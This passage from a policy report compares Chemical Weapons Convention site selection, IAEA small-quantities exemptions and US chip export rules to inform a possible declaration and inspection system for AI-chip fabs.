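The square roots are a likely cause. Suppose one state has a single site in pool A, with a score of 5, and another has 100 sites there, each with a score of 100. The lone site receives 1.5 geographical points and about 2.1 relevance points, while each site in the large state receives 0.06 and 0.51. Although the lone site's score is a twentieth of the others', it is between four and 25 times as likely to be drawn as any one of them, depending on the rest of the pool. A site with such a low score can be in pool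 A because each state's sites are divided into thirds separately.

British figures are consistent with this. Between 2015 and 2019 the United Kingdom received 30 OCPF inspections, and 84 to 91 British organisations declared such production each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). That is about 7 per cent a year, compared with a worldwide rate of about 4 per cent in 2015. The comparison is rough because one organisation can have several sites.

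Under the Convention, then, low-relevance plants are less likely to be inspected, though the likelihood also depends on the country. If chip plants were selected by a score of this kind instead of a threshold, a fab owner could not be sure whether inspectors would come. The advantage is that the owner could not rule out inspection by keeping output just below a known figure.

### The dispute over who receives the inspections

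The draw for OCPFs gives most weight to fair geographical distribution and the relevance of each site. These two aims conflict because dangerous chemistry is not spread evenly across regions. In the selection for 2022, Asian states had 59 per cent of the OCPFs open to inspection but were due to receive 51 per cent of the visits. Eastern Europe and Latin America together had 9 per cent of the sites and were due to receive 16 per cent of the visits.

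A government with many relevant plants can argue that its industry should not receive most of the inspections when every member has made the same promise, and that a country that is never inspected gets no practice in hosting inspectors. A government with two or three unremarkable plants can answer that repeated visits to them waste effort while hundreds of better-equipped sites elsewhere have never been inspected. In October 2011 the Executive Council adopted guidelines that partly met both concerns. Sites without a previous inspection should have priority, no state should go much more than eight years between industry inspections, and at least 50 per cent of states with inspectable sites, preferably 60 per cent, should receive a visit each year. The plans for 2021 and 2022 covered 56 and 53 per cent of these states.

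The annual cap on inspections in any one state means that inspections match the distribution of plants even less closely. When the draw selects more sites in a state than the cap allows, the OPCW reassigns the surplus inspections to other states. For 2022, the correlation between the number of sites each state had declared and the number drawn there was 0.98, but it fell to 0.89 after the OPCW reassigned the surplus.

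Some members also objected that inspectors were returning to the same plants too soon, so the OPCW changed its selection method in 2019 to make repeat visits less likely. It planned 34 repeat visits for 2020 and 16 for 2022. If a site makes both scheduled and unlisted chemicals, the OPCW also counts it as already inspected if inspectors have visited it under either set of rules.

This relief may not last. By 2022, three-quarters of the 79 states with inspectable sites had almost no uninspected OCPFs left, and OPCW expected another 15 states to run out within a few years. Only four or five states would still have a large number. Each state is capped at 20 visits a year, so five states could take at most 100 inspections. OPCW inspected 137 OCPFs in 2024. At that rate, at least 37 inspections a year would have to be return visits to countries whose plants inspectors had already seen.

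Members also disagree about how to divide inspections between categories. The argument for moving visits to Schedule 2 is that those sites handle known weapon ingredients. The argument for OCPFs is that there are 19 times as many of them, that some could be converted to weapons work, and that a typical one already waits three decades for a visit. A Schedule 2 inspection uses more than twice as many inspector days as an OCPF inspection, so giving up 40 OCPF visits would free enough days for only 18 or 19 more at Schedule 2 sites. The chance of a visit would rise from 18 to about 26 per cent for Schedule 2 sites and fall from 3.1 to 2.2 per cent for OCPFs.

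As of 2026, the published record showed no agreement on a permanent method for selecting sites. Neither the 2007 method nor the 2011 method includes the proposals from member states that Part IX allows for, because members had not agreed on how to use them. The OPCW has called both methods interim for that reason, and still did in March 2023. Members discussed the selection of both OCPF and Schedule 2 sites again in 2024. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on the draft budget for 2027, but no decision on a permanent selection method among the OPCW documents from mid-September to early November of that year. In practice, members decide the split between categories in each budget.

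### What a declaration and a visit cost

American officials estimated in 2025 that about 725 businesses spend a total of 15,815 hours a year on the Convention's paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance*, which summarises the official notice. That is about 22 hours per business, or three working days. The figure has changed little. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2019) estimated 14,813 hours for 779 respondents, or about 19 hours each, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposals, Submissions, and Approvals* (2010) estimated 16,047 hours for 816, or about 20 hours each.

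Individual responses vary widely around the averages. In 2025 a single response took between 10 minutes and 12 hours, and the 2010 notice gave an upper figure of 577 hours. Plants that make only unlisted chemicals file the fewest forms. If nothing has changed since the previous year, they can send a one-page certificate saying so, as BIS explains in its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*. BIS makes no special allowance for small firms, saying that most American chemical plants belong to large businesses and that it already asks for the minimum.

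In Britain, organisations whose activities with Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals fall below the declaration thresholds still report to the government, so that it can compile its national totals. The UK applies no minimum quantity to these reports. In 2025 there were 253 entries of this kind. In the same year, one organisation submitted a declaration for Schedule 1, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals. More than three times as many organisations therefore reported activities below the thresholds as declared activities above them, although some may appear in both groups.

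An agreement that exempted small fabs but required each government to report total national wafer output could have the same effect. The fabs would avoid international inspection but would still have to complete a form every year. There are far fewer fabs than chemical users, though, and fabs already record their wafer starts, so the reporting would probably take little extra work.

The cost of an inspection is harder to establish. American rules require a company to report its total cost to BIS within 90 days of a visit, and BIS suggests itemizing staff time, producing records and any shutdown of a production line. BIS does not release companies' declarations and reports to the public, so the individual figures would stay private. For the OPCW, an average OCPF visit took eight inspector days in 2024 and an average Schedule 2 visit took 18. A shutdown would be the main concern for a fab,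 because fabs run continuously and a wafer spends weeks or months in production.

### Late and inaccurate declarations

The selection method depends on the quality of the declarations, and many of these arrive late. For 2023, 88 states had activities to declare and 68 of them (77 per cent) met the deadline of 30 March 2024, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Of the 20 late states, ten filed within 30 days and ten took longer. The Secretariat also wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023, to ask whether they still had anything to declare.

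The number of states that filed their declarations late peaked at 48 for 2003. It was down to eight for 2018, then rose to 28 for 2019, when the deadline fell in the first weeks of the pandemic. More recent figures suggest a plateau. For 2024, 69 states with declarable activities filed on time and 21 filed late. For 2025, 66 met the 31 March 2026 deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

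Filing a declaration a few weeks late probably does little harm. The OPCW selected its OCPF sites for 2022 from the declarations it held on 5 November 2021, seven months after the filing deadline. A much longer delay can exclude a new site from the selection or leave the OPCW choosing from old information. Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, 364 days late.

Errors are more common than long delays. In 2024, inspectors recommended that governments provide further information in their declarations after 108 of the 200 industry visits, and 11 visits raised issues that needed more attention. At three OCPFs, inspectors found on arrival that the site was not subject to inspection because the declaration was wrong. Those visits could have gone to other plants, and they caused trouble for companies whose sites should not have been inspected.

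### Plants that never enter the draw

None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended with what the OPCW calls an uncertainty. This is some evidence that declared plants are doing what their governments say, but it is weak because inspectors took and analysed samples on only six visits. It is almost no evidence about undeclared sites. Anyone making weapons in secret would avoid declaring the plant, and Syria added a production facility to its declarations only after the OPCW had questioned them.

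Routine inspections would not have found any trouble at small exempt plants, because inspectors do not visit them. A clean record at declared sites therefore cannot show that the 200-tonne threshold was safe, or that it was too strict.

Challenge inspections and comparisons of exporters' and importers' trade figures can also reveal undeclared activity. No member requested a challenge inspection in 2024. In the declarations for 2023, 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals were large enough for the OPCW to compare, and the two sides' figures did not match for 567 of them, or 70 per cent. Most of these discrepancies probably have ordinary explanations, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. But with so many mismatches, a delivery to an undeclared plant would be hard to distinguish from a clerical error.

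## Case histories of exempted or undeclared small producers

A plant can escape inspection because it is small enough to be exempt or because its owner is hiding it. A lower threshold can help if an exempt plant later grows into one that matters, but it does nothing about hidden plants. The best evidence comes from outside the chip industry: a fifty-year-old exemption for states with little nuclear material, a Japanese sect that built a sarin plant, and Syria's incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons.

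### An exemption for small nuclear holdings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make them. Each state signs a safeguards agreement, reports its material and admits inspectors. Many of these states have no reactor and only a little uranium, for instance as shielding in hospital equipment. In 1974 the IAEA standardised an exemption called the small quantities protocol to simplify safeguards for them.

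The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) ties eligibility to limits in paragraph 37 of the agency's model agreement. These are 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each of thorium and of the most depleted uranium. Weakly enriched uranium counts for much less than its actual weight, so a state could hold about 125 kg of uranium at 4 per cent enrichment, typical of reactor fuel, before reaching the 1 kg limit. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* notes that the state also could not have any nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor.

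Some of these limits are generous. The limit for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, the same amount that the agency estimates might be enough for one bomb. The uranium would first have to go through an enrichment plant or a reactor, though, and a state with the protocol was supposed to have neither in operation. The limit for plutonium is far below the agency's one-bomb estimate of 8 kg.

The agency granted a small quantities protocol if it knew of nothing that disqualified the state, and afterwards it had few ways to check whether the state qualified. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, explain that the 1974 text suspended most reporting duties and all inspections. A state did not have to send an initial report of its nuclear material. The agency could not make the ad hoc inspections that would normally check that report,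 or the special inspections it can request when a state's information does not satisfy it.

In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors acted on this weakness. It kept the protocol but changed its text and eligibility criteria, according to a later IAEA resolution. A state that has or plans a nuclear facility no longer qualifies. Under the revised text, a state must send the initial report, admit inspectors, and tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The old text required notice only about six months before nuclear material entered the facility.

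The Board kept the quantity limits and dealt with the problem by requiring small holders to report. The same approach could work for chips. An exempt fab could stay free of routine inspection but file one baseline report and give notice when it orders newer equipment, rather than when it starts the first new wafers.

The Board could not impose the new text, because each state had to accept it in an exchange of letters. On 30 June 2025, 86 states had protocols on the revised text and 13 still had the original, according to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The 86 include latecomers such as Timor-Leste that never had the old version. Five states had amended the original text in the preceding year and one had given it up. In June 2026, more than twenty years after the Board's decision, the loophole was still open in a few countries,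 and the EU was still urging them to adopt the revised text (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). Negotiators would find it easier to put a reporting duty into a chip agreement at the start than to add it later.

The remaining states, which kept the old text, cannot get a safeguards conclusion, the agency's annual finding on whether a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For 2024 the agency drew one for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. Even an honest government with a few kilograms of uranium therefore cannot get the agency to vouch for it. No public evidence shows that any state has built a weapons programme behind one of these protocols, but this is weak reassurance because the agency had so little access under the original text.

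### Saudi Arabia outgrows its protocol

Saudi Arabia had a protocol on the original text while it was building a small research reactor in Riyadh. In September 2023, when the reactor was nearly complete, the Saudi energy minister announced that the country would give up the protocol, according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023). Loading the reactor with fuel would have ended the exemption anyway. USAGM, which oversees the US government's foreign broadcasters, dates the formal request to July 2024. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

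UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025) attributes the end of Saudi Arabia's exemption to the kingdom's plans for more nuclear energy. Saudi Arabia is therefore a fair example of an exempt producer that grows openly. Its intentions are less certain, since the crown prince has said for years that the kingdom will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. The exemption ended in an orderly way, but Saudi Arabia largely chose when, after the IAEA had asked for the change for years.

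Even full safeguards mainly cover what a state declares. To look for undeclared work, the IAEA relies on the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives it wider access. A nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 does not include an Additional Protocol. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said other measures in preparation come close to one.

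A limit on present holdings also doesn't measure how fast a state could exceed it. The IAEA has drawn up inspection plans that account for this speed for 45 states that have the Additional Protocol and a clean record. Its analysts estimate how long the state would need to complete each possible route to weapons material, and sort the routes into those of up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. Shorter routes, and those using more sensitive material, get more inspection. The agency found that this hardly changed the total number of visits. The equivalent measure for a fab is how soon its owner could begin making AI chips, which may predict the fab's future importance better than this year's wafer count.

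### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. It had used sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before. The sect built its production plant inside a building it passed off as a shrine. Japan's Ministry of Justice dates the plant to between November 1993 and late December 1994, more than two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

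The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered 70 tons of sarin, according to Crime Library's *False Prophet*. That is about 70 times the amount of Schedule 1 chemicals that a country may hold under the Convention, and some 700,000 times the 100 grams at which a medical or research laboratory must be declared. *False Prophet* is a popular account, and its figures for the plant's capacity are inconsistent. At the stated batch size of 17.6 pints, the stated output of two tons a day would take around 200 batches.

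The sect produced far less than it had planned. An accident shut down the plant in the summer of 1994, and it was not running when the sect attacked the subway. Estimates of its output are uncertain but run to some tens of kilograms. Even 20 kg would be 200 times the 100-gram threshold and twice what the Convention allows in a year at any facility other than a country's main one.

Both the planned and the actual output would therefore have crossed the threshold if the work had been lawful. But the thresholds apply to permitted work, and sarin made for murder is illegal in any amount, so declaring it would have meant admitting a crime. The duty to declare also falls on the government, and Japan could not have declared a plant it did not know about. After it learned of the plant, it declared the site to the OPCW, which inspected it and confirmed its destruction, according to *OPCW Confirms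 Destruction of Terrorist Chemical Weapons Facilities*.

Lowering the threshold from 100 grams to 1 gram would have made no difference to this group. The police had a better chance of finding the sect through its purchases, because it bought good equipment on the open market. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) still describes national implementation of the Convention, together with the capacity to protect citizens from chemical incidents, as the most effective preventive measure.

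The comparison with chips is limited. A sect could fit a sarin plant into one building with equipment from ordinary suppliers. A modern fab costs billions of dollars and needs lithography machines that only a handful of companies make, so a private group could hardly build one unnoticed. A government could more plausibly hide AI chip production in a fab it had declared as making something else.

### Syria's declaration

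Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and had to declare its whole chemical weapons programme. Its first declaration listed 41 facilities at 23 sites. OPCW staff soon found that the declaration was inconsistent. They have reported 26 problems with it since 2014, and only seven had been resolved by March 2026.

The Syrian government that made the declaration fell in December 2024, and its successors have given inspectors wider access. The OPCW now thinks that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Between March 2025 and March 2026 its staff visited 20 locations and found at least two that Syria may have to declare. A sample from one location tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents.

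The 100 are leads, some of which may turn out to be offices or empty stores, and the two counts may define a site differently, so subtracting 23 from 100 does not give the number of hidden weapons sites. Inspectors did not choose the first 20 locations at random, so the two declarable ones among them do not give a rate for the rest. The OPCW does conclude that the former government withheld information on the extent of its programme.

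Evidence can be lost during a delay even when a government cooperates. In August 2025 experts from the old programme told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The cylinders might count as chemical weapons, but poor security delayed the inspectors' visit until late January 2026. When the inspectors arrived, Syrian officials told them that the cylinders were missing. The next day the officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

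None of this involved a threshold. A state must declare its weapons programme whatever its size, and the unresolved problems involve large quantities of agents and munitions. The false declaration was still somewhat useful, because inspectors could compare it with samples, documents and interviews. A false wafer count from a fab would likewise give inspectors a specific claim to check, for example against the plant's purchases of blank wafers.

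### Challenge inspections and their record

A lower declaration threshold puts small, compliant plants on the list sooner, so their growth shows up in the annual figures. It does little about companies that stay just below the threshold wherever governments set it, as chip makers have done with export limits, and nothing about plants whose owners hide them. It also adds harmless sites to a list that OPCW inspectors already need decades to get through.

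The Convention addresses hidden plants through challenge inspections, which a member can request when it suspects another member of violating the treaty. The suspicious government may ask for an explanation first. If the OPCW's Executive Council has not resolved the government's doubts within 60 days of a request for clarification, the government can ask for a special session of all members under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*. It can still request an inspection at any point in this process. Once it does, the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority of its members to find the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty.

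The accused state cannot refuse the inspection. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors enter the country, and must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. It may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

A delay of four and a half days would be enough to clean a small laboratory or take cylinders to a scrapyard. A fab's operator would gain less from it, because the plant's most advanced lithography machines weigh more than 100 tonnes and take months to install, so inspectors would still find them. But staff could remove the wafers and wipe the production records, and inspectors who could tell what the plant was able to make might then not learn what it had made.

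No government has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW has rehearsed the procedure, including in a trial in the United States in 2001. In the treaty's early years, American officials repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection there. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one instead of launching airstrikes on Syria in April 2018, after the chemical attack on Douma. Members already had a partial alternative, because a 2013 Council decision allowed inspectors to visit other sites that a member identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

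Governments' reluctance to request challenge inspections is probably political. An accuser has to disclose some of what its intelligence services know, and it may face a request in return. If the inspectors miss the plant, the accused government gets a clean result. After nearly thirty years without a request, the first one would also be a diplomatic event, whatever the inspectors found.

Syria's government kept a large part of its chemical weapons programme undeclared for eleven years while every other member had the right to demand an inspection, which is evidence against the right's value as a deterrent. The right may still deter some governments from cheating, and in that case a lack of requests would be a sign of success.

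OPCW staff cannot make up for the members' reluctance. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan, and that no member had sent a sufficiently substantiated request. The IAEA can ask a state for a special inspection on its own initiative, a power that the original small quantities protocol suspended. A chip agreement could give its inspectorate a similar power. It could also schedule short-notice visits each year to a few exempt fabs chosen by lot, so that a visit would not require an accusation.

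## Chip rules already in force that draw lines by node, memory and volume

The United States already sorts chip plants by technology. Since October 2022 it has limited what companies may sell to advanced plants in China, and since 2023 it has limited how far companies that take American chip subsidies may expand there. Officials had to define an advanced plant in terms that an equipment supplier or plant manager could check. Companies then had commercial reasons to look for ways to fall just outside the definition. An international declaration system would face both problems.

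These rules, however, are one country's rules on trade and subsidies. They do not require Chinese fabs to declare anything to the US government or give it access, and the United States does not accept the same limits on its own plants. The rules are good evidence on whether node and memory are workable criteria, but they reveal very little about whether rival governments would accept equal duties to report.

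### Where the lines fall

The lines cover three kinds of chip. Logic chips have either flat (planar) transistors or raised and wrapped-around (non-planar) ones, which work better at small sizes. DRAM is a computer's working memory, and the dies in an HBM stack are DRAM. NAND flash keeps data when the power is off, and its makers add capacity by stacking memory cells in layers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the original limits. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) summarises the memory limits as DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less and NAND with 128 layers or more. The bureau has since replaced the DRAM test and added limits on HBM and on orders to foundries, which are fabs that make chips other companies have designed. Each row below gives the date of the version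 it describes.

| Line | What puts a plant, product or project over it | Who checks or reports | Who is spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (2022) | 16/14 nm node or newer, or non-planar transistors at any node | Suppliers to the plant | Plants making only older, planar chips |
| NAND flash (2022) | 128 layers or more | Suppliers to the plant | Plants making fewer layers |
| DRAM (January 2025) | Cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections per die | Suppliers to the plant | Plants making less dense memory |
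| HBM (December 2024) | Bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre | The memory's seller | Makers of ordinary memory |
| Foundry orders (January 2025) | Advanced logic, unless the designer has clearance or the packaged chip has few enough transistors | Foundries and packaging companies | Older planar nodes and most small chips |
| CHIPS Act subsidies (2023) | Growth of more than 5 per cent at an advanced plant, or 10 per cent at an older one, in a country of concern | The subsidised company | Companies that took no subsidy |

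The export rules set no minimum output, so they treat a pilot line that starts 200 wafers per month at 14 nm the same as a fab that starts 50,000. They exempt older technology but not small volumes, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention eases its requirements by both tier and quantity.

The second logic test applies to non-planar transistors whatever the node is called, which helps because node names are loose. Intel has sold chips with non-planar transistors from a 22 nm process since 2012, so a plant running that process would meet the test even though 22 nm is an older node than 16 nm. An analyst can check the shape of the transistors with an electron microscope.

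### Checking a plant from outside

Suppliers need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that their goods will help make advanced chips. The fab that receives the goods does not have to report anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) lists warning signs that a supplier must resolve before shipping. One is an order for equipment designed for advanced chips from a fab that supposedly uses older technology. Another is a new customer that shares senior engineers with a company on the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements.

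The chip rules have to define what counts as one facility, as the Convention does for plant sites. The bureau counts each building separately, so a company with an older line in one building and an advanced line next door could buy freely for the older line. If the buildings are connected so that wafers can pass between them, the bureau treats them as one facility unless the supplier can show otherwise. A fab agreement could avoid having to separate buildings by counting the whole site, as the Convention does for unlisted organic chemicals, but it would then cover a company's old line because of its new one.

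The December 2024 rule also created a lighter route for older fabs, and it is the closest that the export rules come to a middle tier. Some fabs are on the Entity List although they do not currently make advanced chips. Under an exemption called Restricted Fabrication Facility, suppliers can send such a fab equipment for older processes without a licence, as long as its entry on the list allows it. The exemption leaves out equipment essential to advanced production. The supplier must

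- notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, with the price and a description of the goods;
- report each installation of chip-making equipment within 30 days;
- confirm every year that the equipment is not making advanced chips;
- tell the bureau within one business day of learning that it is.

Only one fab qualified when the rule came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the exemption to produce 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year, or 714 filings. Because the fab was on the older side of the line, its suppliers did not have to apply for a licence, but they still had a lot of paperwork. Such reports would be useful in a chip agreement because they track equipment and so give early warning, much like the notice of new facilities in the revised nuclear protocol.

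### Two rewrites of the DRAM test in seven weeks

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the repeating pattern of a memory chip, and it seemed a natural counterpart to the node in logic chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its half-pitch test in December 2024 because fabs could stay within the limit and still increase memory density substantially, by arranging each cell more compactly or by stacking dies. The test had also failed to cover HBM, the memory that matters most for AI.

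The bureau replaced it with tests of the finished chip. DRAM now counted as advanced if each cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For a stack of dies, density is their total capacity divided by the stack's footprint. Eight stacked dies with 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre each have a combined density of 0.8, well over the limit. A fab with an older process could therefore no longer stay exempt by stacking dies.

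The figures came from an industry roadmap, which gives the dimensions an 18 nm memory chip should have. A memory cell usually covers six squares with sides equal to the half-pitch, so its area at 18 nm is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres.

The December limit was meant to leave the reach of the controls unchanged, but it left some memory plants outside them because actual chips did not match the roadmap. On 16 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the roadmap describes a theoretical model and that DRAM sold as 18 nm has larger cells. To cover more chips, it raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, which corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21 nm by the six-squares formula, and lowered the density limit to 0.20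 gigabits per square millimetre.

The products of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, show how much small differences in these limits mattered. In 2019 CXMT described its first process as 19 nm, one nanometre outside the limit that Washington set three years later, so the figure cannot have been chosen to evade the rule. In early 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined a newer CXMT chip that held 16 gigabits on about 67 square millimetres, a density of about 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. The plant that made it would have passed the density test under the December limit and failed it under the January one.

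The January rule also added a test for dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link the layers of a stack. Such a die is probably meant for HBM, and an inspector could recognise it before stacking. A smaller correction changed "gigabytes" to "gigabits" in the note on how to calculate density. A byte is eight bits, so a company reading the December note literally could have calculated a density one-eighth of the correct figure.

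The episode is a reason to base a declaration system on physical measurements rather than names, and to test those measurements on real chips before signing. One agency took seven weeks to correct its own mistake, and dozens of treaty members could take years to agree on a correction unless the numbers were in an annex that a technical body could revise.

### A limit on memory speed, with a count of the stacks

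The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) draws its line by bandwidth density rather than by generation. It divides the speed at which a stack delivers data by the area the stack covers, and sets the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A limit on speed alone would have been easy to get around, because a processor designer could use more, smaller stacks. The rule also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, so a maker cannot avoid it by writing its own specification.

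Every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the limit, so it separates HBM from ordinary memory and covers every HBM maker, however small or old its product. A second threshold, 3.3, separates the generations of HBM, and suppliers of stacks below it may qualify for an exemption from licensing. For example, an early HBM2 stack that covers 100 square millimetres and delivers 256 gigabytes per second, or 2.56 per square millimetre, could qualify, but an HBM3 stack of the same size that delivers 819, or 8.19 per square millimetre, could not.

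The exemption's conditions are a working example of bookkeeping for AI hardware. The company designing the finished chip must buy the memory directly from the supplier, which must ship it straight to the packaging plant. If the plant's owner is not based in the United States or a listed partner country, the finished chips must go back to the memory supplier. The supplier then counts the memory stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it sent.

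If the number of memory stacks a supplier sends differs by more than 1 per cent from the number in the chips that return, the supplier must hold back the finished chips and all further memory for that customer or packaging plant until someone explains the gap. A supplier that sends 10,000 stacks and finds 9,880 in the returned chips, for example, has a gap of 1.2 per cent. If it cannot resolve the gap, it must report it to the bureau within 60 days of finding it. The bureau expected about ten such reports a year. An inspectorate could make the same comparison between countries, checking the stacks that memory fabs declare against those in the processors that packaging plants declare. The Convention's comparison of import and export figures has the same purpose, though most of those figures do not match. Memory stacks should be easier to reconcile than chemicals because they come in whole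 numbers and go to few buyers.

### Designing down to the limit

Companies adapted to the chip rules faster than the government revised them. In November 2022, a month after the first limits on AI chips, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of its then-leading A100 processor. Nvidia had slowed the processor's connections to other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put it under the limit. This was lawful, and Nvidia said openly that the chip met the government's test. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did, and restricted more of them in October 2023. Any published threshold encourages companies to stay just below it, and a declaration threshold for fabs would too.

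Other buyers lied about what they were ordering. A foundry manufactures from a customer's design and may not know independently what the chip is for. From October 2023 the bureau told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could also forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, which is a poor guide to performance anyway.

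The best-known case involves Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which American rules cut off from advanced foundries in 2020. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip-making. The matter became public in October 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and had alerted the American authorities. It stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

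If the figure of 2 million is roughly right, the foundry would have recorded the wafers, node and date accurately, but under the wrong customer's name. An inspector reading a correct declaration of node and output would not have learned that the chips were AI processors for a company barred from having them.

### The foundry rule and its transistor count

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued new rules for foundries and added more Chinese and Singaporean organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). Under the foundry rules, when a foundry or packaging company wants to ship a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or newer, or with non-planar transistors, the chip is presumed to be a restricted AI chip for data centres. The presumption does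 not hold if the designer has clearance, or if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and an eligible company vouches for the count. That company must be either the foundry itself, if it packages the chip outside China and other countries under American arms embargoes, or a packaging company on an approved list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose node and transistor count because a foundry can establish both without running the chip or trusting the customer's description of it. The foundry knows its own node and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

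The rule estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. The limit is 30 billion. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion and passes. Two of them in one package count as 50 billion and fail, so buyers cannot avoid the limit by ordering small dies and joining them later. A typical 16 nm process fits around 30 million per square millimetre, so a single die would need 1,000 square millimetres to reach the limit, more than the roughly 858 that a standard lithography machine can print at once. Foundries at the older end of the controlled range can therefore clear almost any single-die product with one multiplication.

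The bureau also wrote future revisions into the rule. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because ordinary processors will keep gaining transistors. For chips with HBM, it stays at 30 billion. Scheduling revisions in advance is a sensible way to keep a threshold current, and governments could agree on such a schedule once instead of renegotiating the figure every few years.

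Chip designers can be cleared in two ways. "Approved" designers have been vetted by the government, and the first list named 33, nearly all of them large companies, such as Apple and Western Digital. "Authorized" designers are companies from Taiwan or listed partner countries that have not been vetted but let the foundry report on them. Every quarter the foundry tells the bureau who these designers are, which restricted or presumed-restricted chips they bought, and how many. It also submits a completed questionnaire about each company. The bureau placed this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips for their many customers.

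The rule sets no minimum quantity for reporting, so a start-up that orders one batch of AI chips appears in the quarterly file, while Nvidia, as an approved designer, does not. The Convention takes the opposite approach. The chip rule makes sense for detecting customers with false identities, since a front company is likely to be small and new, but it would make little sense for a system meant to count the world's AI processors.

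### What stands at the end of 2026

The authorized category was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approved status and would have kept its authorized status for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

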